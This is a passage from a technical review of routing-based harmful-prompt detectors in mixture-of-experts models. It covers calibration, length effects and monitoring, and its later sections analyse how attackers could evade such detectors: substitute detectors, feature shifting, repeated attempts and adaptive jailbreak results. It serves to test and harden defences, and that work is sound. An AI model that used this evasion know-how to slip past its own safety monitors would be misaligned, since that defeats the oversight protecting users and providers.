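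Using only the middle layers might help, but it might also make a detector respond more to a prompt's topic, because routing differed most between subjects in those layers in Bandarkar and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues' detector also raised more false alarms with only the middle layers than with only the late ones. Training on harmful and harmless prompts in every major language the service supports is probably a better solution, though it takes more labelled data.

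### Long and short prompts

The dilution that defeats plain-average probes on very long prompts also matters for expert loads at more ordinary lengths. Fifty relevant tokens make up 25% of a 200-token prompt but only 1% of a 5,000-token one. If f is their share of the prompt, a linear detector on expert loads gives the score

s = f × s_request + (1 − f) × s_rest,

where s_request and s_rest are the scores that the two parts' expert loads would get separately. If the request scores 4 and the rest scores 0, the short prompt scores 1 and the long one 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the request in the short prompt but not in the long one.

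Lowering the threshold for long prompts recovers only part of the loss, because the signal shrinks faster than the random variation between tokens averages out. With 25 times as many tokens, the signal is 25 times weaker, but the random variation is only about five times smaller. Differences between documents in topic or language don't average out at all, so the real loss is probably larger. Attention can reduce the loss by carrying information about the request into later tokens and changing their routing too.

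RouteScan's normalisation does not prevent dilution. Its coverage statistic also stops being useful in long prompts. *MoE-Spec* (2026) notes that large numbers of tokens can use nearly all the experts, so a long prompt can do so whether or not it is harmful. Scoring short windows of the routing trace would avoid both problems.

Short prompts have the opposite problem, because their scores vary more. Suppose harmless 200-token prompts have normally distributed scores, and the provider sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. If all the variation came from independent tokens, the standard deviation would be twice as large for harmless 50-token prompts, and the same threshold would flag about 12% of them. The figure would be lower if some of the variation came from differences between prompts. A single threshold can therefore produce false alarms on short prompts and miss harmful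 requests in long ones.

### Recalibrating and monitoring the detector

An update that raises every score can cause many false alarms without lowering the AUROC, just as an unfamiliar dataset can. If harmless scores are normally distributed and the threshold stays fixed, a rise of half a standard deviation increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and a rise of one standard deviation increases it to 9.2%.

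A provider should therefore check the detector after every change to the model, its number format, the serving software or the GPU type. It can run a fixed set of labelled prompts through the new set-up and compare the scores with the old ones. If the AUROC has not fallen, recalibrating the threshold is enough. If it has, the detector needs retraining on routing data from the new set-up. A service that runs the same model in several set-ups may need a separate threshold for each one.

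Total expert use is a poor substitute for this check because it can look normal even when the routing of particular prompts has changed. Lee and colleagues found that different fine-tuning methods left each expert's overall share of tokens within a similar range, even though some methods preserved the expert selections for individual tokens much better than others.

Because traffic changes, the provider needs to monitor the detector between updates. The share of requests flagged is a rough guide to the false-positive rate, but the provider should track it separately for each language and length range, because the overall rate can be low even when one group's rate is high. If 5% of harmless requests are in a language with a false-positive rate of 20%, and the rest have a rate of 1%, the overall rate is only 1.95%.

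A sudden rise could also mean that harmful requests have become more common. Rerunning the fixed set would show whether the detector's scores have changed, and reviewing a sample of the flagged prompts would show whether the flags are correct. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points requires about 9,500 harmless prompts in each language. For less common languages, a provider may have to send every flagged prompt to a text classifier until it has collected that many.

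## Could an attacker make a harmful prompt route like a harmless one?

An attacker might be able to do this, but no published study appears to have tested a routing detector against someone trying to evade it. The nearest evidence, from residual-stream probes, is discouraging. In one test, a probe missed 75% of harmful answers when the attackers ignored it, and 93% when they trained a similar probe to practise on.

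### What counts as success

An attacker succeeds only if the detector raises no flag and the model gives a useful harmful answer. The chance of success is

P(success) = P(harmful answer) × P(no flag, given a harmful answer).

A test should measure both whether a prompt gets a harmful answer and whether it avoids the detector, because an attack that works better without a detector can do much worse with one. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreak prompts against one model and sent them to another. Without a detector, one method got harmful answers 31.7% of the time and a second method 24.2%. With their detector, 0.5% of the first method's prompts got a harmful answer without being flagged, compared with 13.2% of the second's.

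Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two kinds of disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A test that counts every compliant answer as a success would therefore overstate the danger. But the difference between the two results suggests that other disguises might reduce accuracy even less.

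### What the attacker knows

The least informed attacker can write prompts and read the model's replies, but has no access to its weights or the GPU measurements. Lv and colleagues assume this kind of attacker for RouteScan. Such an attacker can still learn something about the detector if the provider visibly blocks flagged prompts.

An attacker who has the weights of the deployed model or a closely related one can record the routing of any prompt and train a substitute detector on public benchmarks. This threat is realistic because all four models in the RouteScan tests have public weights. The substitute may not match the real detector exactly, since compression or fine-tuning can change the deployed model's routing.

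The best-informed attacker has the detector, or can submit prompts to it and see the scores, so they can check every prompt before using it in an attack.

### Arguments for and against

Many different prompts produce similar routing records, which makes it easier for an attacker to disguise a harmful one. An expert-load vector discards token order, and at each layer most directions in the residual stream have no effect on the router. Avinash also found that the kind of task accounts for much of the routing pattern in OLMoE, so a harmful and a harmless prompt for the same kind of task may route similarly.

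An attacker can also evade a linear detector without exactly reproducing a harmless prompt's routing. The detector reduces the whole routing record to one score, and only that score has to fall below the threshold. In the earlier example, harmful and harmless prompts differed on average by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 400 routing features. Shifting every feature by that amount toward the harmless average would give a typical harmful prompt the score of a typical harmless one, and each shift would be much smaller than the ordinary variation between prompts.

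Making those shifts could still be hard. The attacker can change only the text, and changing one word can alter the routing of many later tokens at many layers. Random changes would mostly cancel out, so the attacker needs changes that consistently push the score in one direction. The attacker probably can't rely on avoiding a few experts, either. Siddiky concludes that the evidence from Mixtral doesn't support the idea that a small fixed set of experts explains harmful behaviour.

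A provider could make evasion harder by also flagging load vectors unlike those of ordinary traffic. In gpt-oss-20b, the attacker would then have to keep 768 expert loads within their normal ranges at once. RouteScan has no such check, so a prompt with a very strange load vector could pass. The check would add false alarms, especially for rare languages and unusual prompt lengths.

The defender's other advantage is that the model has to understand a request to answer it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that internal signals of harm can persist in two Llama models even when a jailbreak succeeds. Those models are dense, however, and in an MoE model the signal could lie in directions that don't affect routing. Experiments are still needed to measure how hard evasion would be.

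### Tests against adaptive attackers

None of the unfamiliar jailbreaks used to test RouteScan targeted the detector, so its high scores on them are not evidence about adaptive attackers. Lv and colleagues also don't report how many of the test jailbreaks got a harmful answer. In their introduction, they cite 2026 research reporting that input text can influence routing enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour.

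Aremu and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, on the dense model Qwen2.5-7B. They ran two versions of the jailbreak generator AutoDAN. The ordinary version searched for prompts that got harmful answers, and the adaptive version also rewarded prompts that evaded a substitute detector. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each real detector missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

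| Detector | Input | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | Internal state | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Internal state and secret key | 68% | 37% |

The adaptive attack helped most against the probe, because an independently trained substitute learns nearly the same direction as the target probe. For the two text classifiers, the attacker practised on a smaller Qwen3Guard model, which gave no advantage.

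Aremu and colleagues' own method, the activation watermark, fine-tunes the model so that its internal state moves towards a secret random direction when it gives a harmful answer. An attacker who doesn't know the direction can practise only on a different one. The adaptive attack reached 37% against the watermark, but an attacker could use the non-adaptive version instead, which reached 68%. The watermark also lowered scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks by one to two points, and Aremu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who can query the detector.

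A routing detector would probably behave more like the ordinary probe. Its weights come from patterns already in the model, so an attacker with the same model and similar training data could learn much the same weights.

Results can also depend on the model's architecture. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) gave the attacker access to the detector, a linear probe on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. The probe flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the defence it triggered cut the attack's success rate from 15% to 1%. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer. The Falcon-Mamba probe also wrongly flagged 21% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, so it may be robust partly because it flags too readily.

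### Red-teaming by developers

In red-teaming, a developer asks people or programs to attack its own system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four rounds of red-teaming in which Anthropic paid participants up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an undefended model's answer. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

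| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

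The system with a probe had the lowest rate, with one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. But one vulnerability is too few to show that this system is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the two text classifiers in the third row, attackers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

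The zeros also depend on who tested the systems. Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort. The system in the last row has the advantage of also monitoring answers, which a prompt-only detector can't do.

Anthropic's earlier probe results are weaker evidence because, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, their red-teamers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about the probes. They add that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model being attacked. The same concern applies to routing detectors.

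Google's results show that a detector can catch most known jailbreaks and still miss many new ones. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests, and used an automatic grader to confirm that the answers were still harmful. Their selected probe had missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, but it missed 42.5% of these rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a detector, had done worse than the probe on known jailbreaks but missed 20.7% of the rewrites. The rewrites were not tailored to either detector, and a tailored attack could do better. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

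### Layers of defence

A provider can combine a routing detector with a residual-stream probe and a text classifier, but the protection depends on how their flags are combined. Suppose an attacker's prompts evade the routing detector 40% of the time and the text classifier 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. Using just these two, 8% of the attacker's prompts get through if the provider blocks any prompt that either one flags, compared with 52% if it blocks only prompts that both flag.

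| Arrangement | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Routing detector alone | 40% |
| Text classifier checks only what routing flags | 52% |
| Either detector can flag a prompt | 8% |

Running the text classifier only on prompts that the routing detector flags takes little compute and reduces false alarms, but a prompt that evades the routing detector never reaches the text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this weakness in two-stage systems. Sending a small random sample of unflagged prompts to the text classifier would help the provider notice such attacks. Letting either detector flag a prompt catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. This helps less if the same prompts evade both detectors, which is more likely when routing is paired with a residual-stream probe than with a separate text model.

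Checking the answer as well as the prompt adds a different kind of protection. In Anthropic's tests, replacing separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that read both together roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. The combined classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Providers can limit what attackers learn by keeping detector scores private and withholding routing traces from untrusted users. Hiding traces does little for an open-weight model, since anyone can produce them. Blocking a prompt immediately also reveals the detector's decision. Flagging it silently for later review reveals less, but lets the model answer. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that silent monitoring can become hidden surveillance of users if it isn't clearly disclosed.

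A provider could also keep secret which experts its detector uses. Yang and colleagues' vision-language detector worked nearly as well with a random half of the experts as with all of them, so a provider could build many versions. But those versions would probably learn the same signal, so a prompt that evades one might evade the others. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would.

Retraining a detector on successful attacks can close known gaps, but the training data should also include harmless prompts in the same disguises. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe at first flagged 78% of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak template. After they added such prompts to its training data, it flagged none. RouteScan was trained on harmless prompts without disguises, so it could make the same error. An attacker can adapt after each update, so the provider has to repeat red-teaming with new attacks.

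### How to test a routing detector

A good test would cover all three levels of attacker knowledge and report results for each. As in an ordinary test, researchers should fix the threshold in advance at a low false-positive rate and report false alarms on sensitive topics separately. Otherwise a detector could appear robust by flagging too many harmless prompts.

The test needs a fixed query budget for each harmful request, covering both the model and any detector the attacker can use, because even a good detector can fail under repeated attempts. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 misses 28% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If every attempt got a harmful answer and had an independent 28% chance of evading the detector, the attacker would succeed at least once in three attempts 63% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts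 96% of the time. Rewordings of one request aren't independent, so the real success rate would rise more slowly. If the provider suspended an account at its first flag, the chance would stay at 28% for each account. Researchers should report success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and state what happens when the detector flags an attempt.

An attempt should count as a success only if it raises no flag and the answer scores at least half as high as an undefended model's answer, as in Anthropic's tests. Reporting the success rate with the detector switched off would show how much of the protection comes from the model's own refusals.

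Finally, researchers should attack a residual-stream probe and a text classifier that protect the same model, with the same budget. They need to develop new attacks for each detector, because reusing prompts tailored to the routing detector would make the others look stronger than they are. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes about 300 harmful requests per detector. Researchers should also try to evade the routing detector and the probe together. Adding routing makes a system more robust only if the pair is harder to evade than the probe alone at the same false-positive rate.
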